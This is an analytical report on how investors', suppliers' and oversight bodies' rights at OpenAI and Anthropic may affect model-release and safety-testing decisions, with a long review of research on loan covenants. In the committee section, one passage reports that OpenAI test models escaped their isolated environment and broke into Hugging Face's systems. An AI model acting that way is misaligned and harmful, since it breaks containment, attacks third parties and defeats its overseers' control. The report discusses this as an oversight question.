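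The amendment also changed Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI's launch dates. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, but that these payments are now capped. The cap is $38 billion, according to GeekWire, citing The Information, and OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue. Suppose a safety delay costs OpenAI $1 billion in sales. Microsoft would permanently lose $200 million if OpenAI falls short of the cap, but would only receive that money a little later if OpenAI still reaches the cap before 2030. Microsoft therefore has less reason to object to a delay if OpenAI expects to reach the cap, though it would still care about the value of its shares in OpenAI.

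The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress either. In February, the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two announcements, concluded that the April terms had ended the AGI clause, and Directions on Microsoft agrees. They are clearly right about payments and cloud exclusivity. But Microsoft's rights to research methods were due to end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement doesn't mention those rights, so the panel may still have that one function.

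Either company could have agreed to further changes without announcing them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. A public prospectus would probably describe the contracts in far more detail, as Anthropic's did.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the right that applies most directly to safety decisions. Its board's four-person Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its concerns go well beyond catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee could also stop a chatbot so badly designed that it would harm people's mental health.

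OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee's authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before the restructuring closed, strengthened this power. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The for-profit must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general secured matching terms on halting releases, according to Delaware News (2025).

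The memorandum also requires the for-profit's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, when deciding safety and security issues. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. For example, if testers want six more weeks and the question reaches the board, no director may vote against the extra time on the grounds that Microsoft or SoftBank would lose money. Of the known terms, this one most directly rules out the kind of influence that an unused right might have.

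The rule has some gaps. It applies to directors, but under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). A manager who expects Microsoft to object could ask for three weeks instead of six, and the board would see only the smaller request. A director could also bring a partner's wishes back in by sincerely arguing that OpenAI can't benefit humanity without Microsoft's data centres and so shouldn't anger Microsoft over three weeks.

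Unlike most of the rights in these agreements, the committee's power is known to have been used. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company did not push back. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring and is often critical of OpenAI, but the report cites the trial transcript.

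Kolter did not name the models or give dates, so the requests may have come before the memorandum. His testimony still shows how a veto can work without a formal refusal. The company waited when the committee asked, presumably knowing that the committee could insist. Someone counting only vetoes would also miss the committee's informal questions. If the committee can delay a model by asking for data, a cloud partner with consultation rights might similarly affect a launch, though nobody has documented a case at OpenAI.

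Not every delay at OpenAI comes from the committee. In August 2026 the company slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections. Kolter had testified in May, before the slowdown, so it can't have resulted from either of the two formal requests. It is not known whether the committee took part in the decision or whether any partner objected.

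The power to halt a release may also come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were not publicly available at the time, so halting a launch would not have prevented the attack. The committee also has authority over safety practices during development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority but may have a low *E*.

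The committee's independence is another weak point. In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the for-profit's board. Later that month the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who serve on both boards would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits", a pressure that exists whether or not a partner holds a veto.

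The foundation also has its own consent rights. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry votes for directors. These rights resemble the protective rights that Microsoft got in 2019, but a charity holds them. They make it harder for a cloud partner to gain seats on the for-profit's board by investing. The committee can still halt a release even if that board wants to go ahead.

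| Right | Holder | Reach into safety decisions | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of "major decisions", from 2019 | Microsoft | Indirect, through the company's structure | Approved the 2025 restructuring; never refused a request |
| Declaring AGI alone, until October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Could keep the most advanced models from Microsoft | None known, but gave OpenAI leverage in 2025 |
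| Withholding money until OpenAI restructured | SoftBank and others | Indirect, through the deadline | OpenAI met the condition in October 2025 |
| Reclaiming money if the restructuring failed (reported) | Investors from 2024 | Indirect, in the same way | None known |
| Products ship first on Azure, from April 2026 | Microsoft | Could limit how OpenAI stages a release | No known dispute |
| Approval of changes to the mission, a sale or new voting shares | OpenAI Foundation | Indirect, through who controls the company | No known refusal |
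| Halting a release | Safety and Security Committee | Direct | Two formal requests for delay; other delays through questions |

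## Do Anthropic's agreements reach safety decisions?

Anthropic has published far more of its contracts than OpenAI has, because a company that lists its shares in the United States must file its important agreements. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement came with 33 exhibits, and a final prospectus followed in November. These documents show who elects the board and which partners can withhold money, but Anthropic often blacked out the figures that would show when a partner may do so.

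### An approval list that outsiders couldn't read

An earlier version of Anthropic's charter required special approval for certain decisions, from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the holders of voting preferred shares. This account comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. A separate agreement, which Anthropic kept private, listed these decisions.

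The rule made it easier for the investors' director to block a listed decision. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, because four make only 57%, so the investors' director and two allies were enough to block a decision. The four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now elect would have needed a fifth vote to pass one. On a board of five, 61% means four directors, so the investors' director would have needed only one ally.

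How much this mattered for safety depends on what was on the list. If it contained only share issues and a sale of the company, the right was protective and had little to do with launches. But investors' consent rights can be much broader, as Xerion's were at Red Leaf. A right over senior appointments, for example, might have covered the choice of a head of safety.

Anthropic's managers knew what was on the list and could plan around it, but outsiders could not tell which decisions to examine for signs that managers had anticipated an objection.

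Amazon's preferred shares had no votes, so Amazon had no part in electing this director. That right belonged to investors with voting shares, and a cloud partner could have benefited from it only if those investors wanted the same thing.

The rule was gone by September 2026, when Anthropic amended its charter ahead of the listing. According to loops, the charter then left the investors' director one special power. Anthropic could issue certain kinds of new shares, such as those for an employee option plan, without this director's approval, but existing investors would then get protection against dilution. loops thought a private investors' rights agreement probably gave the director other powers too.

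Anthropic included an investors' rights agreement in the October exhibits. Since the listing, a general shareholder vote has filled the three board seats that the Trust doesn't control, and the founders hold a majority of that vote. Outside investors can no longer fill a seat on their own.

### Large stakes without votes

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, hold Class N shares. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have the same financial rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no votes "except as otherwise required by law".

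The published figures for Amazon's stake seem to conflict. Zinner cites 14.6%, from the final prospectus. This is Amazon's share of all outstanding stock after the listing and the private sale alongside it, but before the banks sold some extra shares. It includes shares Amazon received when its notes converted at the listing. Rijo, writing about the October exhibits, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

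The most likely explanation is that the two percentages have different bases. The cap may be a percentage of a total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' options. Amazon's 14.6% of the existing shares would be 12% of a total about 22% larger. The cap may also have applied only to some of Amazon's shares, or only until the listing. In any of these cases, Amazon has no share of the general vote.

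According to the prospectus, Google's stake is 13.4%, below the 15% cap that Fortune reported in June 2026. A delayed release can't trigger either cap, because the caps limit only how much of Anthropic each partner may own.

The votes "required by law" give Amazon and Google one consent right. Under Delaware law, a class of shares can vote separately on a charter change that would harm that class's own rights, even if its shares are otherwise nonvoting. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, so they probably hold most of the Class N shares and could block such a change. The right only protects the share class and doesn't cover launches.

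They can also sell their shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, but that all Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon therefore can't hand control to anyone by selling. A large sale could still push down the share price and make Anthropic's staff poorer, but it would also lower the value of Amazon's remaining shares, so a threat to sell over a launch date would not be very believable.

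### Funding that depends on revenue or chips

Google's conditional funding has the clearest link to launch dates of any partner right in the filing. Google committed $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on conditions, including revenue targets. After the listing, $10 billion was still conditional.

The payment condition affects a safety decision only when expected revenue is close to the target. Suppose the next payment requires $24 billion of revenue in a quarter and Anthropic expects $25 billion. A delay that reduces sales by $0.5 billion would not affect the payment, but one that reduces them by $1.5 billion would prevent it. If Anthropic expects $30 billion or $20 billion, neither delay would affect the payment.

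Anthropic's managers can tell how close the company is to the redacted targets, though outsiders can't. They might shorten a delay to avoid risking Google's payment, even if Google would have paid anyway.

This pressure is probably weak now, because the remaining $10 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic expected to keep from the listing and private sale. Missing a target would also cost Anthropic less than the full $10 billion, because it wouldn't have to give Google anything in return, and a listed company can sell shares to other investors instead. The condition mattered more in spring 2026, when three times as much money depended on it and Anthropic was still private, yet Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos.

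Amazon's conditional funding depends on computing capacity, measured in units that Anthropic also blacked out. If the units count chips that Amazon has delivered, delaying a launch wouldn't affect the count. If they count capacity that Anthropic orders or uses, a delay might affect it slightly, though Anthropic could use the chips for other work in the meantime.

The chip maker AMD has a similar arrangement. It agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner reports that AMD paid $2.5 billion of this at the listing. That payment covers the first $2.5 billion the milestones would have released, and later milestones can release up to $2.5 billion more. Releasing a model late doesn't stop AMD from delivering chips, so these milestones have little connection with testing.

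### Broadcom's notes

Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay Broadcom's chip rent with notes, but it can't draw any of the $42 billion as cash. Rijo gives the interest rate as 9% a year on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter rather than paid in cash.

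If Anthropic pays $2 billion of rent with notes during a Breach Period, after a year it owes about $2.27 billion, compared with $2.19 billion at the normal rate. The difference of about $87 million is a real cost, but a small one for a company with $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The higher rate also applies only to notes issued during the Breach Period.

The contract's definition of a breach determines whether a delayed release could start a Breach Period. Unpaid rent would most likely count, but Anthropic has enough savings to test a model for six more weeks and still pay its rent. A delay would be more likely to cause a breach if the contract also required minimum revenue or cash.

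In normal conditions, the notes may make it easier for a lab to be cautious, because deferring rent leaves it with more cash during a delay. The lab must eventually repay the debt with interest, but a pause is less likely to turn into a cash crisis.

Besides leasing chips to Anthropic and lending it money for the lease payments, Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's filing warns the loan could create conflicts of interest. As a lender, Broadcom mainly needs Anthropic to stay in business, which could make Broadcom more cautious than a shareholder hoping for fast growth. But a lender worried about repayment might also want Anthropic to bring in revenue sooner.

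Zinner rightly points out that the filing shows suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but not that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic has changed any decisions because of how it expected suppliers to react.

### What Anthropic blacked out, and what it didn't file

US securities rules let a company omit contract terms that it treats as private or confidential, provided they are not material. Roughly, a term is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Rijo found that Anthropic used this rule to withhold chip prices, Google's targets, Amazon's capacity units, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

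The rule protects investors and wasn't written with safety in mind. A revenue target attached to $10 billion may be immaterial to someone buying shares in a company worth more than $1 trillion, but it can still matter to a manager choosing between four and six weeks of testing.

The lack of a contract for selling Claude through a partner's cloud may be a bigger problem than the redactions. Rijo's breakdown of the exhibits includes financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease and a credit agreement, but no contract of that kind. A parity term like the one FTC staff found would most naturally appear in such a contract.

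The exhibits therefore don't establish whether Anthropic has agreed to parity. Such an agreement would probably affect staged releases more than anything in the financing agreements does.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust holds most of the unused powers meant to protect Anthropic's public mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes a design in which the Trust's power to elect directors grows over time. Since February 2026, the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

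The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve renewable one-year terms. They choose new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and Amazon and Google have no vote in the choice.

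The Trust does use its power to elect directors. In April 2026, for example, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its most important unused power may be its right to remove the directors it elects, which it is not known to have exercised. A board majority can dismiss the chief executive, so a chief executive who expects the Trust's directors to oppose a launch has a reason to delay it even before they vote.

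Jay Kreps, one of the directors elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not filled the seat by early October. For about five months, the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on their own. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken a tie.

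The second weakness is permanent. Sharma reports that one of the Trust's four seats has additional approval requirements, so the Trust can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats on its own. Anyone who can withhold that approval may influence the choice without ever doing so, because the trustees have a reason to pick someone who will be approved.

The September charter also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions. loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The first could apply if Anthropic planned to give a cloud partner its own copy of a model. The trustees could then raise the transfer with the directors they elected, or replace those directors, but notice alone doesn't let them stop it. Having to give notice might also discourage managers from making a transfer they would have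 trouble defending.

### Who decides on a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team checks whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company may then delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment, and the plan based on it, is good enough.

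The policy makes one exception that gives the Trust something close to a veto. Both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the case for releasing a model relies heavily on comparing its risks with those of rivals' existing models. This would apply if testers found that a new model would help attackers, and managers argued for releasing it largely because rivals' models already give nearly as much help. The Trust isn't known to have refused to approve such a report.

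This right covers only one argument for a release, not releases in general. Managers who expect the Trust to refuse could avoid the comparison and rely on new safeguards instead. That would make the launch safer if the safeguards work, but not if the managers only rewrote the report. The right is also part of a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter.

Press accounts disagree about how far the Trust's authority goes. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the registration statement that rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. The second account is more accurate for ordinary launches, because the trustees have to work through the directors except on certain risk reports.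 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release much more directly.

### The founders' vote

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. That is enough to elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders also own Class A shares, and Rijo found two agreements that permanently give Amodei the votes of two charities that hold stock.

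If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 70% to 30% against a merger, the Class F votes split the same way and the merger fails. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the joint company for 90 days.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from its partners as shareholders. A cloud company can't buy enough stock to replace the three directors, and it can't force a merger that the founders oppose. But the arrangement doesn't make the founders cautious. Amodei belongs to the group that controls the vote and is one of the two people who make the final judgment on a risk report, so the founders' vote is a weak check on that judgment.

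### Could the Trust be powerless?

Before Anthropic published the trust agreement, the AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Anthropic hadn't shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If a large enough group of investors could end the Trust, the trustees might avoid provoking them.

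The Trust then appointed Kreps. The post's author welcomed this in an update, but also suspected, with about 75% confidence, that Anthropic had timed the announcement to limit bad publicity from the post. Either way, the appointment showed that the Trust could elect a director, but not what would happen if that director opposed a profitable launch.

In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. The Trust's special share could become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and a large majority of several classes of shares. loops therefore reasoned that any way to dismantle the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic filed that agreement as an exhibit later that month.

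Mowshowitz concludes from the filings that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on limited matters. Employees who leave for a competitor lose these shares. Amazon's and Google's shares have no ordinary votes, so the cloud partners no longer seem to be the trustees' main worry.

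The founders' power might still influence the Trust. If the trustees wanted a director who would slow down releases, they would have to consider whether the founders could persuade enough employees to overrule them. But a public campaign against the Trust would hurt the founders by damaging Anthropic's reputation for safety, and many employees might refuse to support it. In terms of the earlier worked example, the founders' *K* is probably high, and the trustees have a fair amount of freedom to act.

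According to Sharma, the trust agreement also lets the trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share each go to court to enforce its terms. Other investors can do so only if they hold at least 10% of the votes, not counting the founders' share and any stock the trustees own. They must have held that much for a year and must keep it until the case ends. A public investor would need to own tens of billions of dollars of stock to qualify. Amazon and Google own more than 10% of the company, but their shares presumably don't count because they have no votes.

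If the founders and trustees agreed to ignore part of the agreement, hardly anyone else could enforce it. Sharma also asks how disputes between managers, the board and the Trust would be resolved, and whether the arrangements would survive the financial pressure of a delay.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but worries that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds in health, security, economics and physics give his view some support. They would need good technical advice to judge whether a model needs two more weeks of testing or six, and without it they will mostly accept what the managers recommend.

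| Right | Holder | Reach into safety decisions | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving matters on a private list (earlier charter) | 61% of directors, or the preferred shareholders' director | Unknown, because the list was private | None known; gone by September 2026 |
| Separate vote on charter changes that harm Class N shares | Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | None on launches | None known |
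| Withholding funding if revenue misses a target | Google | Indirect; a delay could miss a target, but the targets are redacted | No known refusal; $10 billion still conditional |
| Withholding funding tied to capacity | Amazon | Probably slight; the units are redacted | No known refusal |
| Higher interest on notes issued in a Breach Period | Broadcom | Indirect at most | None known |
| Electing and removing four of seven directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Potentially strong, through the board | Has elected directors; no known removal |
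| Advance notice of certain transfers (September charter) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Direct for transfers of capable models, but can't block them | None known |
| Approving risk reports that rely heavily on rivals' risks | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Direct, but only for that argument | No known refusal |
| 50.1% of the general vote | Founders | Indirect, through three directors and votes on mergers | No known contested vote since the listing |
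| Overruling the Trust | Founders together with employees | Indirect, through who controls the board | None known |

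## Do unused rights change behaviour in other companies?

Most of the partners' rights at OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have been used, and two labs are too few to show a pattern. There is far more evidence on ordinary companies and their lenders, because listed US companies file their loan agreements and publish quarterly accounts. Researchers can use these to compare what a lender was entitled to do with what thousands of borrowers did.

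### Staying just inside the limit

A financial covenant is a limit that a borrower agrees to stay within, such as total debt of no more than four times its yearly operating earnings. A borrower that breaks the limit is in default even if it has never missed a payment. The lender can then demand the whole loan back at once and cancel any credit the borrower hasn't drawn. The lender has neither power until the borrower breaks the limit, so a covenant that the borrower keeps is an unused right.

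For example, a company might owe $380 million and earn $100 million a year, under a loan covenant that limits its debt to four times its annual earnings. If its earnings fall to $90 million, the most it may owe drops to $360 million. The company might then cancel a new warehouse and use the money to repay $20 million. The lender would see that the company had complied, but only the company's managers would know that the covenant was why they cancelled the warehouse.

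Researchers look for such cases by plotting how close each borrower is to its limit. If borrowers ignored their covenants, about as many should end up slightly over the limit as slightly under it. If many companies are just on the safe side and few are just past it, a pattern economists call bunching, that suggests managers acted to stay within the limit.

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, used a large database of corporate loans and found clear support for the idea that managers act to avoid breaching loan covenants. They also found that lenders set covenant limits tightly, as "trip wires", and that breaches were fairly common and not always a sign of financial trouble. Managers therefore had plenty of chances to learn what follows a breach.

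Twenty years later, Bordeman and Demerjian repeated the work and extended it to 2019 in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* (2022). Most of the results held up, though they depended somewhat on how wide the chart's bars were. But there was no evidence that borrowers intentionally avoid violating debt-to-earnings covenants, the most common kind.

Poor data probably explains that gap. Researchers usually estimate how close a borrower is to its limit from a standard accounting database, but each contract defines debt and earnings in its own way. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) instead used the actual limits and figures in company filings from 2000 to 2016. Breaches made up 1.1% of the 14,623 covenant readings it could compare, against 19.5% in the estimated data. About 96 of every 100 estimated breaches never happened. One reason is that the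 database leaves out unused credit, which many contracts let borrowers count as an asset.

With the true figures, 30.0% of observations fall in the band just inside the limit and only 0.6% in the band just outside it. The same bunching appears for debt-to-earnings covenants. Some companies disclose how they stay within their limits. The electronics manufacturer Vishay told investors in its report for 2010 that its methods included "deferral of capital expenditures and other discretionary spending".

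Bunching doesn't show what a borrower gave up, because a manager can meet a limit by cancelling a warehouse, by choosing more flattering accounting, or by persuading the lender to loosen the limit beforehand. Only cancelling the warehouse changes the business. The 2024 study found moderate evidence that some lenders had loosened limits just in time. The companies that publish their exact figures are also larger and more indebted than the rest, so covenants probably matter more to them than to a typical company.

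### Limits on what a borrower may spend

Some loan agreements cap the borrower's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment. The borrower can exceed the cap only if the lender agrees, so the cap works as a consent right over ordinary business. In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2006) found such a cap in 32% of 3,720 loan agreements with 1,931 US companies. A few were very specific, such as the separate limit that Chalone Wine Group's lenders set on its spending on wine barrels.

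For 483 of the agreements, Nini and colleagues compared the cap with what the company then spent. Nearly 30% of the companies spent less than the cap by no more than 1% of their total assets, compared with about 16% expected if spending had been distributed smoothly. Only 12% exceeded the cap by up to 2% of assets, and some of those probably had the lender's permission.

In the year before the agreement, almost half of the companies with a new cap had spent more than it would allow. Afterwards fewer than 10% did, and over 60% were below it by no more than two percentage points. This makes it less likely that borrowers accept only caps that match what they already planned to spend. These companies might have cut spending anyway, because lenders tend to impose caps on companies that are doing badly. But falling profits alone wouldn't explain why so many stopped just short of the cap.

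This closely resembles the worked example of the lab and its partner, except that the lab has to guess at the kind of limit a borrower can read in its contract.

### Cutting back before any breach

A covenant can also affect companies that only fear a breach. Teoh (2023), in *Anticipating binding constraints*, looked for this fear in companies' quarterly calls with investors. A program searched the transcripts for sentences about covenants and separated those about the future from those about the past or present. Matching the calls with accounts and reported breaches gave 138,111 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2020.

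Companies' discussion of future covenant trouble peaked in the quarter before a breach, which suggests that managers often expected it. Companies that voiced such worries cut capital spending by about 12 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), while an actual breach was associated with a cut of 7.8 basis points. Worried companies reduced investment more than equally profitable companies that weren't worried. Worried companies that never breached a covenant also cut investment.

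Counting breaches would miss all of this. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, talk of future covenant trouble more than tripled among companies with covenants, while breaches rose much less.

Of the research on loans, Teoh's comes closest to measuring an anticipated reaction, because the lender had no power to act when the company cut spending. But a manager who mentions covenants on a call may also know of a lost customer or a failing product, and would have cut spending anyway. Teoh controlled for earnings and how close the company was to the covenant's limit, but couldn't control for what only the managers knew.

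*Reading between the lines*, by Cho, Görtz and colleagues, found something similar in the annual reports of listed US companies from 1993 to 2024. They trained a language model on 23,687 hand-labelled passages, then used it to separate companies that were short of finance from those that expected to be. Most companies that expected a shortage didn't have one the following year. They had been saving cash in the meantime, which may have prevented it. Companies may also warn of more trouble than they expect. The study covers all financing problems, not only lenders' rights.

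Managers who fear a lender's reaction sometimes hide the problem instead of fixing it. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2018) summarises research on the earnings forecasts that companies publish before they breach their loan terms. Managers were more likely to make these forecasts too optimistic when they had a higher risk of losing control to the lender, and less likely when the lender could easily detect it or their own reputation was at stake. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, which predicts that formal authority can discourage people from sharing information.

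### Why the best-known studies measure something else

The most cited research in this field is about what happens after a breach. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, studied loans with covenants that required a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion differs little from one with $0.95 billion, but only the second company's lender can demand its money back. Chava and Roberts therefore compared companies just above and just below the limit. They found that after a breach, quarterly capital spending fell by about 1% of the company's capital, a 13% drop from the earlier level of spending.

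That is the effect of an activated right. The comparison can't measure anticipation, which makes the measured effect smaller. For example, three otherwise identical companies would each invest $100 million if they had no covenants. The first is far from its limit and invests the full amount. The second is just inside its limit and invests $94 million to stay there. The third has crossed its limit, and its lender makes it cut back to $87 million. Comparing the second with the third gives an effect of $7 million, although the covenant reduced investment by $6 million at the second company and $13 million at the third.

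The 2024 study of measurement error casts doubt on the sudden fall in investment at the covenant limit. With the true covenant figures, investment was still lower after a breach across the whole sample. But when the researchers dropped the 2.3% of observations furthest from the limit, the estimated fall shrank by more than two-thirds, and in a narrower band around the limit it disappeared. They concluded that the original result doesn't show that breaches cause companies to invest less. The finding is consistent with managers cutting investment before they reach the limit, which would leave little further fall once they reached it. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that companies in trouble invest less whatever their lenders do.

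### Rights that the lender waives

When a company breaches a loan agreement, its lenders can gain the right to demand repayment. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) report in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* that lenders almost always waive the breach, but that the threat of demanding repayment gives them considerable influence over the company.

Lenders can get substantial concessions in return for waiving a covenant breach. Digital Generation Systems broke a covenant in September 2005 and got a waiver that November. In exchange, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved its capital spending limit, and tightened the limits on its dividends. The company's quarterly report mentioned the smaller credit line and "certain other changes". Nini and colleagues found the details of those other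 changes in the loan agreements attached to the report.

Lenders also seem to influence who manages a company. Before a breach, the chance that a company would force out its chief executive in a given quarter was steady at around 1.5%. It rose to more than 3% in the quarter of the breach and to roughly 4% in the next. Companies also hired more turnaround specialists. Lenders don't normally have a right to appoint directors, but Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2014) found that the number of independent directors rose by roughly 30% after a breach.

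These results suggest that Microsoft's approval rights could have influenced OpenAI even if Microsoft never rejected a request, as Michael Wetter testified. Similarly, a bank might waive every breach of its loan terms, and its borrowers might still lose credit lines and chief executives in the bargaining. The studies of chief executives and boards are more relevant to safety than the investment figures, because whoever runs a lab decides how much testing is enough.

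Threats work only if borrowers believe them, and researchers have disagreed about how often lenders respond to a breach. The 2024 researchers found an enforcement rate of about 94% when they repeated an earlier paper's calculation with true figures. That paper, *Lender forbearance*, had estimated a rate of about 10%, which would give managers little reason to fear a breach, but it relied on the standard data, in which most of the recorded breaches never happened. Both studies counted a breach as enforced if the company disclosed it, so the 94% doesn't measure how harsh the lenders were.

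Ebsim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics*, suggest that managers' behaviour depends a good deal on how harsh the consequences of a breach are. They built a model of the economy in which lenders take control of a company's decisions after it breaches its loan terms, and checked it against what US companies did before and after breaches. Managers near the limit cut back to avoid losing control, but only slightly, because the lenders' intervention is fairly mild. Managers cut back much more in advance under a hard limit, which forces every company that reaches it to shrink. A lab's managers might likewise give up a lot of testing to avoid losing a data centre, but almost none to avoid a complaint.

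Some contracts restrict the borrower without requiring the lender to decide anything. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) studied loans in which crossing a limit triggers fixed restrictions but leaves the owners in control. Investment still fell suddenly once companies crossed the limit. The parity term that FTC staff described has a similar design.

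### Constant renegotiation

Lenders and borrowers also renegotiate their agreements often. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loans to US companies and found that 75% had their size, length or interest rate changed before they were due. For loans of more than a year, the figure was over 90%. Changes to the length averaged 64% of the original term, and changes to the amount averaged 43%. Fewer than 18% of renegotiations had any link to a breach or a missed payment. According to Roberts (2014), the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about once every nine months.

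Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, argues that covenants change because the original contract leaves a lot unspecified, lenders and borrowers learn important things after signing it, and amendments cost little.

This supports the argument that companies get rid of terms that are in their way. A right may go unused because the two sides replaced it before it could cause trouble. But the old contract still affects the new one. Roberts and Sufi found that some clauses raise the interest rate automatically when the borrower's cash flow drops. The higher rate gives the borrower a reason to go back to the lender and accept a smaller loan. Borrowers with other sources of money could negotiate better terms.

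*Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009), a second study by the same pair, found that lenders' actions after a breach reduced borrowing most at companies for which other finance was expensive. Borrowers rarely switched lenders, even though their existing lenders had offered worse terms. The lender's rights and the borrower's dependence on the lender seem to strengthen each other here, as they did in the Basho case.

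### Start-ups and their investors

Venture capital contracts are closer to the AI labs' agreements, since they involve young companies and investors who own shares. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 211 of these contracts in a 2003 paper. According to Nini and colleagues' summary of the study, the contracts often tied control to measures of performance, and investors gained more control when performance was poor.

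Rights like these go unused while the company does well. They could start to matter after two bad quarters, as could Google's conditional funding for Anthropic.

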